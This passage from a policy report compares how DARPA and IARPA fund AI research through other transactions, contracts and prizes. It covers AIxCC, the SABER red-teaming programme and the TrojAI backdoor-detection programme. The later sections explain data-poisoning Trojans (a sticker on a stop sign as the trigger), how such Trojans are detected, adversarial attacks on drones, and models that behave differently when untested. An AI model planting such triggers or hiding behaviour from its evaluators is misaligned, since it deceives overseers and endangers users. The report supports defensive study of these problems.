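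It is unclear whether DARPA signed any CLARA agreements by the target date of 16 June, or with whom. The programme's web page named no performers on 16 May, but that was still a month before the target. The trade press covered the call but does not seem to have reported any winners since. This is weak evidence of a delay, because winners can announce their contracts late, as Kitware did with AIQ. Until federal contract records show a signing date, the 126 days is only a planned figure.

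### What the Department does not know about its OTs

The Department's commitments through prototype and production OTs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. GAO's September 2025 review left out research OTs under section 4021 but covered prototype OTs, the kind used for AI Exploration and CLARA. Prototype OTs accounted for about 90% of the $62.9 billion committed from 2021 to 2024.

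One purpose of OTs is to bring in nontraditional contractors. About 94% of the money went to agreements that recorded significant participation by at least one of them, but the Department does not know how much of it those contractors received. An agreement's full value counts toward the 94% whether such a company leads the project or supplies one important part to a large defense firm. The Department therefore can't tell from its central data how well OTs bring in nontraditional contractors.

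The gap is partly due to consortia, groups of companies and universities through which the Department awards about half its prototype OT money. A management organisation runs each consortium, and the federal database has often named that organisation as the vendor instead of the members doing the work. In 2023 and 2024 the Department correctly identified the members in 84% of the relevant records. In data from four consortia, nontraditional contractors led about 50% to 60% of the projects awarded from 2021 to 2023, which suggests that their participation is real.

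The Department also can't track how many prototypes lead to production under ordinary contracts. It reported 48 such contracts for fiscal year 2023, but only seven were correctly identified. Officials told auditors that they had accidentally left a field out of their data request.

OTs can also leave the government knowing less about what the work costs. Suppose DARPA agrees to pay $250,000 for a milestone and the team achieves it for $150,000. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, DARPA would see the lower figure and pay that plus the fee. With fixed milestones, it pays the full $250,000 and may never learn the difference. On a $2 million AI project, the possible overpayment is probably small compared with the cost of auditing. For a weapon system it isn't. Ten of the 18 weapon efforts that GAO examined had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, and officials'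 reasons included a clearer view of costs and a lower risk of overpaying.

The Department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, one of which was to systematically track the standard contracts that follow prototype OTs. Congress had separately told the Department to set up a process for tracking awards to nontraditional contractors and small businesses under OTs by December 2025.

### The 2025 directives and the defense act

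While the auditors were working, the government was pushing officials to use more OTs. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for projects on the Department's software acquisition pathway, which is meant to deliver software to users quickly and in stages. An executive order in April told the Department to prefer OTs in its acquisitions more generally. A 2017 law had already required the Secretary to establish a preference for OTs in science, technology and prototyping programmes. AI Exploration began seven months after that law and almost seven years before the 2025 directives, so the directives can't be the reason DARPA chose OTs for it.

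Congress then changed the surrounding rules in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The Senate had wanted to let more firms count as nontraditional through a test based on their research and bidding costs, but Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025) reports that the final act left this out. The act did greatly reduce the number of contracts covered by the cost accounting standards, according to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026). Because working under those standards makes a firm traditional, the change may let more firms qualify as nontraditional over time, even without a new definition.

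The act also made ordinary contracts easier for firms that already qualify as nontraditional contractors. Section 1826 exempts them from the government's cost principles and from the law on certified cost and pricing data. The law firm Haynes Boone calls this exemption the greatest change to current requirements. If a start-up can sign a FAR contract without these burdens, it has less reason to insist on an OT. But the act also encourages OTs by expanding the use of commercial solutions openings, which are calls for commercial technology that can lead to OTs. The chairman's draft of the next year's defense bill, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, includes an amendment to OT authority, so more changes may follow.

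### How much of the speed comes from the OT

The time saving most directly due to the law comes from not having to follow the FAR's 45-day minimum application period. DARPA could save 15 days by opening a topic for only 30 days. CLARA did not use this option and gave applicants 66 days, three weeks more than the FAR would have required.

The rest of the saving has to come after the deadline. DARPA's original AIQ timetable had work starting 155 days after proposals were due, and CLARA's amended timetable has it starting after 66, so CLARA's planned schedule is 89 days faster. Comparing CLARA's 60 days with the 268 days between the AIQ deadline and SRI's award is misleading because the first figure is planned and the second is actual. Much of the difference beyond those 89 days is due to AIQ running late, which could also happen to CLARA.

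Small awards can't account for all of those 89 days, since SRI's AIQ contract was worth about $1.77 million and would have fitted under CLARA's ceiling. Standard terms and fixed payments look more important. Kitware had to agree a cost estimate with DARPA, while a CLARA team proposes a price for each milestone and marks any objections on an agreement it has already seen. DARPA could do much of this without an OT, since the FAR also allows fixed-price contracts. DARPA's Seedling Week timetable allowed for either instrument, and the accelerated option under a BAA also depends on preset terms.

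The best case for the OT in GAO's review comes from the Space Force, whose officials said that using a prototype OT for a missile-warning system cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months. They did this by using oral presentations and a simpler selection procedure than the FAR's usual one. The saving is the officials' own estimate, and they were comparing the OT with a formal competition for a defense system. A BAA for research already avoids much of that procedure, so DARPA has less to gain from an OT.

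An OT provides a single agreement that a start-up, a university and a large company can all sign, without the clauses that a FAR contract must include. This probably saves some weeks, and it may decide whether a company without government-style accounts applies at all. But an OT negotiated from scratch could easily take longer than a contract with fixed clauses. DARPA's fast calls mostly avoid this delay by giving up the flexibility that attracts lawyers to OTs. AIQ allowed both procurement contracts and OTs under one call, so if DARPA signed an OT with any AIQ team, comparing its signing date with those of the contracts would be much fairer than a comparison based on CLARA.

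## A prize competition: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA gave every CLARA applicant the same model agreement but still had to choose teams from their proposals. A prize competition can avoid that choice because teams do the work first and the agency pays those with the best results. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) offered $29.5 million between August 2023 and August 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. A team could enter with a five-page paper. DARPA paid seven small firms in advance, but every other team had to build a working system before it could win anything.

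### What the teams built and how DARPA scored it

A cyber reasoning system searches a program's source code for errors that an attacker could exploit and writes patches to fix them. DARPA held an earlier contest for such systems from 2014 to 2016, using simplified programs on an artificial computer design. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's description of its own entry, explains that AIxCC moved to real open-source software and let teams use commercial language models during the rounds.

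For the semifinal, DARPA's experts planted flaws in versions of five widely used programs, including the Linux kernel, and ran every system on the same five. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) describes the scoring, in which systems earned points for finding flaws and for patches that fixed them without breaking the software. One multiplier rewarded systems that could handle several kinds of flaw, and another penalised those that submitted too many wrong guesses. The final also rewarded speed, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second.

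Because the flaws were planted, DARPA could measure what share of them the systems found. In the semifinal, the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). In the final, they found 54 of 63 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws in the final and later corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The systems patched 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified".

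The share found in the semifinal had been 37%. Better engineering probably explains part of the rise, but DARPA had also kept only the seven best teams, set new challenges and given the finalists another year, during which the language models improved.

The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA could not calculate what percentage of the real flaws this was, because nobody knows how many the systems missed.

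### The legal basis

The Department of Defense has its own authority to award prizes under section 4025 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements*. Senior officials can use it to reward outstanding research, technology development or prototypes with cash, procurement contracts or other agreements. They must advertise the competition widely and choose the winners competitively. The prize then legally counts as a competitive procurement, so a winner can receive a contract without a further competition. While AIxCC was running, any competition that paid more than $1 million in cash under this section needed an Under Secretary's approval. Congress raised that threshold to $2 million in December 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Prizes for Advanced Technology Achievements*.

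DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) cite section 3719 of title 15, rather than section 4025, as the authority for the competition. Section 3719 lets the head of any federal agency run prize competitions. The rules give no reason for the choice. DARPA may have chosen it partly because prize money under section 3719 stays available until the agency spends it, which suits a competition that pays its last prizes two years after the announcement.

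The choice of law affected who could win. Under section 3719, the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, a company must be incorporated and mainly based in the United States to win cash, and an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident, while section 4025 has no such condition.

Section 3719 also bars agencies from announcing a prize until Congress has appropriated the money or another funder has committed it in writing. This should remove one possible cause of delay after selection, although DARPA's rules still disclaimed liability if appropriated funds were unavailable. The government cannot acquire rights in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent. DARPA wanted defenders everywhere to be able to use the systems, so it made open-source release a condition of accepting the semifinal prize.

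### Replacing review and negotiation with a score

An AIQ applicant had to persuade reviewers that its research would work and then justify its costs. AIxCC's default route, the Open Track, required only a short paper on the team's technical approach. DARPA checked that each paper followed the guidelines but did not score it.

DARPA also didn't need to audit teams' costs, because it had fixed the prizes in advance. A team that finished in the top seven in the semifinal would receive $2 million whether it had spent $300,000 or $3 million on its entry. To win, a team also had to beat a baseline built from publicly available technology, hand over its source code and submit a technical report. DARPA paid one contact or organisation per team and left the members to divide the money.

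Teams agreed to the published terms by entering and could not negotiate them. DARPA could revise the terms without notice, and it published five versions of the rules in the first eight months. A university whose lawyer objected to a clause could only stay out of the competition, whereas a CLARA applicant could send back an edited agreement.

DARPA put much of the work it saved on proposals into building the test. It had to create the challenges, write a scoring algorithm, take public comments on it for 33 days and give teams a place to try out their systems. For the final, DARPA scheduled three unscored practice rounds before the scored one. An agency considering a prize should include this preparation when it compares the cost with that of a BAA.

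### Time to entry and time to money

DARPA announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 and opened registration on 13 December. There was no entry fee, so a team with a clear idea could have entered within days or waited until 30 April 2024. Systems were due on 15 July.

| Event | Date | Days from announcement | Days from opening of registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance prizes for small firms | 18 March 2024 | 222 | 96 |
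| Systems due for the semifinal | 15 July 2024 | 341 | 215 |
| Semifinal winners named | 11 August 2024 | 368 | 242 |
| Final winners named | 8 August 2025 | 730 | 604 |

Time to award is not a very useful measure for a prize, because entrants accept the terms when they enter but are not guaranteed any money. Even the winners could not be paid until slightly after DARPA named them, because they still had paperwork to complete.

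The prize looks much better than a contract as a way to start research quickly. SRI received its AIQ contract 345 days after DARPA published the call. By day 341 of AIxCC, teams had already submitted nearly 40 systems. They could start whenever they liked because they did not need DARPA's money or permission. However, they had to find the money for several months of salaries and computing themselves.

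### The small-business track

DARPA anticipated that some firms could not afford this. Its launch announcement (DARPA, 2023) described a planned Funded Track for up to seven small businesses, to be chosen through a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) solicitation. SBIR is the federal scheme that reserves research money for small firms. DARPA extended the deadline to 3 October, reopened the solicitation later that month and abandoned it in December. The Small Business Track replaced it and gave prizes of $1 million under the same law as the rest of AIxCC.

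DARPA said that the new track would let small businesses compete, but did not explain why SBIR had been unsuitable. Firms that had already applied could reuse their material. The 96 days in the table are misleading for these firms, because DARPA had invited small firms to apply for funding months before the new track opened.

Applicants had 33 days to write a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages. The paper did not need a budget. A panel of government experts scored the submissions, with 35% of the marks for feasibility, 35% for the technical approach and the rest for the abstract, the plan for open-source release and the quality of the submission. DARPA (2024) named the seven winners on 11 March. The rules give the award date as 18 March, 63 days after the deadline. That version of the rules came out 11 days after that date, so the awards were probably made then.

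A panel that reads papers and picks teams is conducting a proposal review, even if the award is legally a prize. The track still took less time than the 126 days planned for CLARA, mainly because each firm received the same sum on terms it couldn't negotiate.

Four of the seven firms the experts chose reached the final: Trail of Bits, Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug. The other three finalists, including the teams that finished first and third, had no advance money from DARPA. It is unclear how much the $1 million helped, because the experts may have picked firms that would have done well anyway.

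### Who reached the final

| Team | Organisation or members | Advance prize | Semifinal prize | Final prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, two South Korean universities and Samsung Research | None | $2m | $4m | $6m |
| Trail of Bits | Small security company in New York | $1m | $2m | $3m | $6m |
| Theori | Security company with staff in the US and South Korea | None | $2m | $1.5m | $3.5m |
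| Shellphish | Academics from three US universities, entered through Shellphish Support Syndicate | $1m | $2m | None | $3m |
| Lacrosse | Smart Information Flow Technologies, a small business | $1m | $2m | None | $3m |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Net Shield LLC, a small business | $1m | $2m | None | $3m |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Not given in DARPA's announcements | None | $2m | None | $2m |

No large defense contractor led any of the six teams whose backers DARPA identified. Perhaps a $2 million prize was too small to interest companies used to having their costs reimbursed, or perhaps they did not want to give away their code. DARPA did not publish a full list of entrants, so some large contractors may have entered and lost.

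The categories of recipient overlap. According to Arizona State University, Shellphish's 25 members came from that university, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Purdue. The team still qualified for money meant for small businesses because it applied through a company. Team Atlanta combined three universities with part of a large electronics firm. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* notes that its leader, Taesoo Kim, is a professor at Georgia Tech.

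Most of these teams could have led a conventional contract. Georgia Tech or any of the companies could have answered a BAA and made its partners subcontractors. An informal group of friends gained more from the prize format, because it could enter without forming a company if at least one member was a US citizen or permanent resident. People under 18 could join with a parent's permission.

The prize was more restrictive for foreign organisations than AIQ, which let them apply. Team members could be of any nationality, but DARPA could not pay prize money to a company based abroad. Section 3719 also applies the citizenship rule to individuals who compete as a group, so a team of mixed nationality had good reason to enter through an American university or company.

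Everyone had to register before competing, and nobody could belong to more than one team. The rules excluded government bodies, government employees acting in their official roles, and the AI companies that had signed collaboration agreements to support the contest.

### Can prizes pay for assurance work?

AIxCC was about the security of ordinary software. This problem suited a prize unusually well because the organisers knew where they had put the flaws, could run the same test on every system and could check most of the results by machine.

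Some assurance problems could also suit prize competitions. An agency could turn AIQ's lowest level into a contest by collecting teams' predictions of a model's score, running a secret test and paying the team that came closest. It could also offer a prize for a proof that a power-grid controller never overloads a line in a given mathematical model, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Under section 4025, Congress ordered a prize competition for tools that detect or watermark AI-generated content. Organisers of such a contest can know in advance which images came from a model. The authority to run the competition ended on 31 December 2025.

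Other questions have no answer key, such as whether a model behaves differently when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Organisers could train some models to do this and score teams on identifying them, much as AIxCC planted flaws. But the winning method might detect only the kinds of behaviour the organisers had thought of and miss those that arise by accident.

Section 3719 allows an agency to have experts judge such work instead, but that requires the kind of review that a scored prize avoids. Prizes also discourage some useful research, because a team that carefully shows that a promising method fails will probably win nothing, whereas a CLARA team could earn a milestone payment for the same finding.

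Cash is also a problem for teams without advance prizes. If all seven firms with advance prizes submitted systems, about 33 of the semifinal entries came from other teams. Three of those teams won a total of $11.5 million and the rest won nothing, for an average of about $350,000 per team. A company might accept those odds for the publicity, but a mathematician with a temporary university post would find it much harder to work for months without pay.

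AIxCC paid in stages. DARPA had committed $21 million of the $29.5 million in prize money, or 71%, to winners before it scored the final. Shellphish's members hoped that the $2 million semifinal prize would let them continue their work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their language models.

This reply works well for the final year, when every team had at least $2 million. It is weaker for the months before the semifinal, when DARPA funded only the seven small firms. DARPA could have funded more teams then, but it would have had to choose them from written submissions, and each additional advance would have made the competition more like an ordinary grant programme.

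### What became of the systems

The rules required finalists to release their systems as open-source software within two weeks of the final. Four teams did so on the day of the results, and DARPA expected the others to follow within weeks. By February 2026, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) had analysed the competition using source code, records of the systems' runs and discussions with all seven teams.

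There is much less public evidence of infrastructure operators using the systems in 2026 than of the systems being released. DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. Representatives of the three winning teams told CyberScoop that they planned to put most of their prize money into further research or explore ways to sell the technology.

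Trail of Bits continued working on software security after AIxCC. In June 2026 it joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which helps open-source projects fix flaws. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that Trail of Bits engineers used OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber in the first week. The article does not mention Buttercup, the company's AIxCC system, so it is unclear whether they also used it.

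AIxCC's scoring favoured patches that developers would probably accept, so it measured acceptance only indirectly. In Patch the Planet, the developers themselves decide. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October 2026 they had accepted 466 of the 679 patches written, while 1,316 findings still awaited a patch. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 accepted changes and found 21 cases where a change had broken or slowed something else.

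## Defense primes and integrators: who performs SABER and TrojAI

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA opened to proposals in March 2025, was far more restrictive than the AI Cyber Challenge, which let an informal group of friends compete against established companies. The organisation leading a SABER team had to be American and able to store secret documents, and two of the three winners known so far are Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. TrojAI, an IARPA programme to detect hidden sabotage in AI models, began taking applications in 2019. It was unclassified, and universities employed most of its known researchers. Secrecy probably explains more of this difference than the choice between contracts and other transactions (OTs) does.

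### What SABER tests

An AI red team attacks an AI system as an enemy would, to find ways to make it fail. According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), earlier research often gave attackers the model's internal weights and full control over its inputs. A real enemy would have to steal the weights, and a printed pattern meant to fool a camera would have to work despite glare, bad weather and changing angles. DARPA wanted to know how much damage attacks could do under those conditions.

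SABER lasts 24 months and includes two exercises, each with four one-week experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. DARPA planned to hire several organisations to develop attacks and one to combine them into a toolkit. A government team uses the tools in the exercises and measures the results.

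DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·*P* + θ_T·*T* + θ_C·*C*)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that DARPA sets for each exercise. If an attack slows a vehicle from 10 metres per second to 6, *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and each weight is one-third, the score is 2. DARPA expects the score to rise by 40% over each exercise, in this case to 2.8. The team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to about 1.7 metres per second, or by still slowing it to 6 but roughly halving the attack's time and cost.

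### SABER's calendar and awards

DARPA published the SABER call on 12 March 2025 with a deadline of 6 May. It extended the deadline at least twice, first to 20 May, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), and then to 3 June, according to HigherGov's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The extensions gave applicants 83 days instead of 55.

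The award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE's $3,888,370 contract to 1 February 2026, 326 days after publication and 243 days after the final deadline. Work under Lockheed Martin's $4,699,075 contract began the same day, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026). Kitware (2026), the software company that also tests theories for AIQ, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER award on 4 May but gave no signing date.

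DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) to plan for a start in early November 2025. BAE and Lockheed Martin started about three months later.

BAE's 326 days are slightly fewer than the 345 that SRI's AIQ contract took, even though SABER has many more security rules. However, a lead organisation needed to have many of its security arrangements in place already. A company without clearance could easily have spent a year getting it before DARPA published the call, and SABER's figures would not include that time.

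DARPA also tried to shorten the negotiations. It declared in advance that any fee between 8.6% and 9.6% was reasonable for a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. If Lockheed Martin's fee is a percentage of all its estimated costs, it lies between about $372,000 and $412,000. DARPA avoided an argument over roughly $40,000, less than 1% of the contract. It also attached model agreements to the call, as it did for CLARA a year later. The wait after the deadline was still only 25 days shorter than for SRI, so the main delay probably came from something other than the negotiations.

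### TrojAI and the Army's contracting office

A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in an AI model and can trigger later. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) gives the example of a model that learns to read traffic signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs, to the training data. The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but anyone can make a car that uses it drive through a stop sign by putting a yellow sticky note on the sign.

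TrojAI's performers wrote software that examines a finished model and gives a probability *p* that it contains a Trojan. The call proposed to score each answer like this, where *y* is 1 if the model has a Trojan and 0 if it doesn't:

score = −[*y*·ln *p* + (1 − *y*)·ln(1 − *p*)]

Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.11 if the model has a Trojan and 2.30 if it is clean, while an answer of 0.5 always scores 0.69. A confident wrong answer therefore scores much worse than an uncertain one. A separate evaluation team ran the software on models that the performers had never seen.

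The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find a Trojan. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which is quick but works poorly on large models. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful in the programme's tests. Removing a Trojan without damaging the model remains unsolved.

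The Army Research Office ran the competition in partnership with IARPA, which did not make the original awards itself. The Research Triangle Park Division of Army Contracting Command–Aberdeen Proving Ground issued the call for the Army Research Office. Applicants had to deal with technical managers at both IARPA and the Army Research Office, and with an Army contracting officer. It is unclear whether the same contracting office handled the second phase, which IARPA added in 2022.

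The Army gave applicants 29 days to send a concept paper with three pages of technical content, and planned to choose the best papers ten days later. The selected teams then had 45 days to write full proposals. They also received each other's contact details and concept papers, without the budgets, in case they wanted to work together. The Army planned to select the winners on 1 September 2019, 122 days after publishing the call. The programme started in 2020, at least four months after that date, but its public documents don't give the signing dates needed to calculate time to award.

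IARPA, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, was still publishing TrojAI's results in January 2026. It released its five new AI programmes three months later, so its AI research continued after TrojAI ended.

### Who the performers are

| Type of organisation | SABER | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Lockheed Martin ($4,699,075), BAE Systems ($3,888,370) | ARM Inc., Peraton |
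| Research nonprofits | None identified | SRI International, International Computer Science Institute |
| Universities | None identified | Boston, Indiana (Bloomington), Maryland (Baltimore), Massachusetts, Purdue, Stony Brook, UC San Diego |
| Smaller firms | Kitware ($4 million), with Scientific Systems Company as a partner | None identified |
| AI developers | None identified | None identified |
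| Evaluators | A government team whose members DARPA has not announced | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories, Software Engineering Institute |

Sandia and the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs, are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). The government pays FFRDCs to do long-term technical work that it can't easily do itself or buy from companies. The Applied Physics Laboratory has a similar role but belongs to a university.

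The table understates the universities' part in SABER if the companies have hired any. TrojAI shows that a list of lead contractors can leave out universities that took part. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* and a fact sheet, IARPA (2024), list the same four primary performers, none of which is a university. But Reese and colleagues' report lists 33 people under its performer teams, and 26 of them have university affiliations. One method it covers carries the names of both Perspecta, a contractor that Peraton later bought, and Indiana University.

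HigherGov shows no subcontracts for Lockheed Martin, and its *HR001126CE030* (2026) shows none for BAE. Either company might be doing all the work itself, or its subcontracts might be too small or too recent to appear. Kitware's partner is known only because Kitware named it. The winner of the single toolkit contract is not publicly known. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in March that DARPA might award more SABER contracts. The two large companies have received two-thirds of the roughly $12.6 million awarded so far, but a few more awards could change that share considerably.

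DARPA received 51 bids for SABER, compared with 13 for AIQ. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AIQ applicants first had to pass a screening of abstracts and SABER applicants didn't. Still, the SABER total suggests that many organisations either already had clearance or hoped to get it.

### What a newcomer would need

BAE's and Lockheed Martin's contracts reimburse their costs, so the government has to trust their records. Many start-ups would struggle with the accounting this requires. According to BAE's award notice, DARPA's contracts office has approved cost reimbursement in advance for all its research contracts, provided that the contractor has an adequate accounting system. The Defense Contract Audit Agency had approved BAE's system. A firm without one would have to separate each project's costs from its general costs, record employees' hours the same way and satisfy the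 government that the method works. A large contractor spreads this expense over hundreds of contracts, but a start-up might have to recover it from one.

The SABER call included a template Other Transaction (OT) agreement with fixed payments for nontraditional contractors. Using it could have spared them this expense, but they would still have had to follow the security rules.

The lead organisation had to show that at least three of its key managers, and enough of its technical staff, were US citizens with final SECRET clearances. It could have up to 90 days after the award to get clearances for other sites and approval for a classified computer system. When an applicant asked whether DARPA would sponsor a winner's clearance to store secret material, DARPA answered that the winner had to be able to do so before the award. This is hard on newcomers, since a company generally can't apply for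 a facility clearance without an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it.

The 90 days may not be enough for those other sites either. Another applicant pointed out that approval of a new secure facility can take more than six months from the start of a programme. SABER's first experiment was due in month five, so a team that waited that long would have missed it or had to do its classified work in somebody else's building.

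Some of the rules made it hard to decide whether to apply. DARPA strongly encouraged applicants to read SABER's security classification guide, which sets out which parts of the work are secret, before they wrote anything. The guide is controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but which the government lets only some people see. To get a copy, an organisation had to send DARPA evidence of its cybersecurity assessment by 31 March, which was 19 days after the call came out and the day abstracts were due. A university laboratory without an assessment would have had to guess how much of its proposed research it could do in its own building.

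Nationality limits whom a team can hire as well as whom it can partner with. Under US export rules, giving controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens in an American laboratory. Research intended for open publication is mostly exempt, but SABER doesn't qualify because DARPA requires performers to get permission before they publish anything about the programme. The lead researcher had to be a US citizen with a clearance. Permanent residents could work only on the parts that were neither classified nor controlled, and everyone at the exercises needed a SECRET clearance. DARPA told universities that they could employ foreign professors and students on a subcontract only if those people were "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. It also told them they would need a plan to keep non-citizens away from classified work. Many AI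 laboratories would therefore have to leave out some of their best students.

Researchers also have to consider their careers, since a doctoral student who spends two years on SABER may have results that nobody outside the programme can read. TrojAI, by contrast, asked for unclassified fundamental research, and IARPA wanted performers to post their code for anyone to use. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's manager, told SIGNAL Media that the performers and evaluators had produced just over 150 publications.

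The last barrier mainly affects organisations that already work for DARPA. SABER's call bars a contractor from providing technical support to the agency while also doing research for it, unless DARPA's deputy director grants a waiver. The same rule covers FFRDCs and similar university laboratories, which can win research awards only as an exception. TrojAI allowed FFRDCs to apply only if they could show that nobody in the private sector could do the work. These rules prevent an organisation from helping to judge its own research, but a small firm that advises DARPA may have to give up steady income for a chance at one contract.

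Evaluators can still do research. SABER's government team will develop attacks alongside the contractors, and TrojAI's evaluators ran experiments. In one, apparently by the Software Engineering Institute, researchers tried to detect when a Trojan becomes active inside a language model. They averaged the model's internal state at each layer, separately for inputs that did and did not set off the Trojan, and used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. For half of the Trojans, the best layer scored at least 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the method needs known examples of the trigger, which the buyer of a suspicious model won't have.

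### Where the AI developers are

No company that builds leading language models appears in either programme. This isn't very surprising for SABER, which DARPA limited to discriminative AI. Such AI sorts or interprets data, as a drone's software does when it recognises vehicles. DARPA told applicants who asked that language models were outside the scope and that experience of attacking them was likely to have only "some relevance". A company such as OpenAI would have had to get security clearances for staff and facilities to attack a kind of model it doesn't specialise in, for perhaps $4 million.

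TrojAI was a better fit for AI developers in its later years. However, its original budget was meant to support 16 to 20 students and recent PhDs, plus eight to ten senior researchers at 20% of their time, or at most two full-time positions. That would fund a great deal of work at a university but would hardly matter to a large AI company.

The absence of AI developers seems to have affected the research. TrojAI could begin its work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. The final report describes today's largest models as an unsolved security problem and calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them. A developer could have given researchers earlier access to larger models, although it might not have let them publish their findings.

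The Department could also keep particular developers out by banning their products. Neither the SABER call nor DARPA's answers to applicants name a developer whose models performers may not use. Both documents date from March 2025, so they don't show which restrictions applied when the contracts began in February 2026. Generative models aren't SABER's targets, but a ban could still affect the program because a performer might use a commercial language model to write attack software. That performer would have to check the terms in force when it signs.

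### Does the work need a prime?

The usual argument for large defense companies is that they have cleared buildings and staff, access to the weapons in question, and a way to get new technology into military use. Cleared buildings and staff clearly matter for SABER. The red team must attend eight experiments, each a week long, which DARPA told applicants to assume would take place near Seattle and at West Point, New York. A company with hundreds of cleared engineers can send the right ones each time, while a firm with five might have to stop its other work.

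DARPA supplies the vehicles and drones from teams already working for it or other parts of the government, so an applicant's own access to weapons matters less. Under the call, the red team won't receive passwords or model weights in advance. Large contractors probably still have an advantage in equipment, because DARPA recommended that applicants propose their own hardware for cyber attacks and electronic warfare, which includes jamming or deceiving sensors. BAE is doing its SABER work in its Electronic Systems business.

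A prime's connections to weapons production don't seem essential either. When applicants asked who would use the results, DARPA named the Pentagon's office for operational testing, an Army office that runs simulated threats, and US Cyber Command. All three could take the toolkit directly. A production line would be much more useful for a programme that built defences into new drones, but SABER excludes work on defences.

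Kitware is the best evidence that a small company can meet SABER's requirements. It is leading the development of physical attacks, and its award is larger than BAE's. DARPA also told applicants that they would get no extra credit for covering every kind of attack. But Kitware was founded in 1998 and had already worked on several DARPA programmes, so its award doesn't show that a new company could meet the requirements.

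Critics of the primes point to their overheads. SABER's public records can't confirm or rule out this criticism because they give the total value of each contract but not how much goes to researchers' salaries. Another criticism is that the primes are too far from the most advanced AI models. This is more serious for TrojAI, where the lead contractors had to wait for models they could study, than for SABER, which isn't about such models.

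The complaint that defense work is shaped to one customer fits SABER well, whoever performs it. DARPA chose the targets, excluded work on defenses and defined success partly by how cheaply an attack could degrade a vehicle or drone. That is reasonable for an agency that wants to know whether its drones will work in a war, but researchers elsewhere will learn little from it unless DARPA approves publication. TrojAI also began with a problem that worried the intelligence agencies, but it produced public datasets and a finding of wider interest, that models can develop weaknesses much like Trojans by accident. A model might learn, for instance, that cows always stand on grass. Some of the methods for finding planted Trojans can also help find these accidental weaknesses.

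### What contractors say would help

George Mason University's *Department of War OTAs through the Eyes of the Contractor* (2026) announces a white paper by Janel Wallace on the problems companies have with OTs. The announcement doesn't include how many contractors she consulted or how she chose them, so it can't show how common each problem is.

Wallace recommends that officials stop bringing FAR requirements, such as certified cost data, into OTs and judge whether a price is reasonable by the value of the work. This would help a start-up that wanted a fixed-payment OT under SABER. Predictable payments would also help, since a small company may run out of cash while it waits for a large milestone payment. She also wants the Department to train more of the officials who can sign OTs, which could shorten negotiations without a change in the law.

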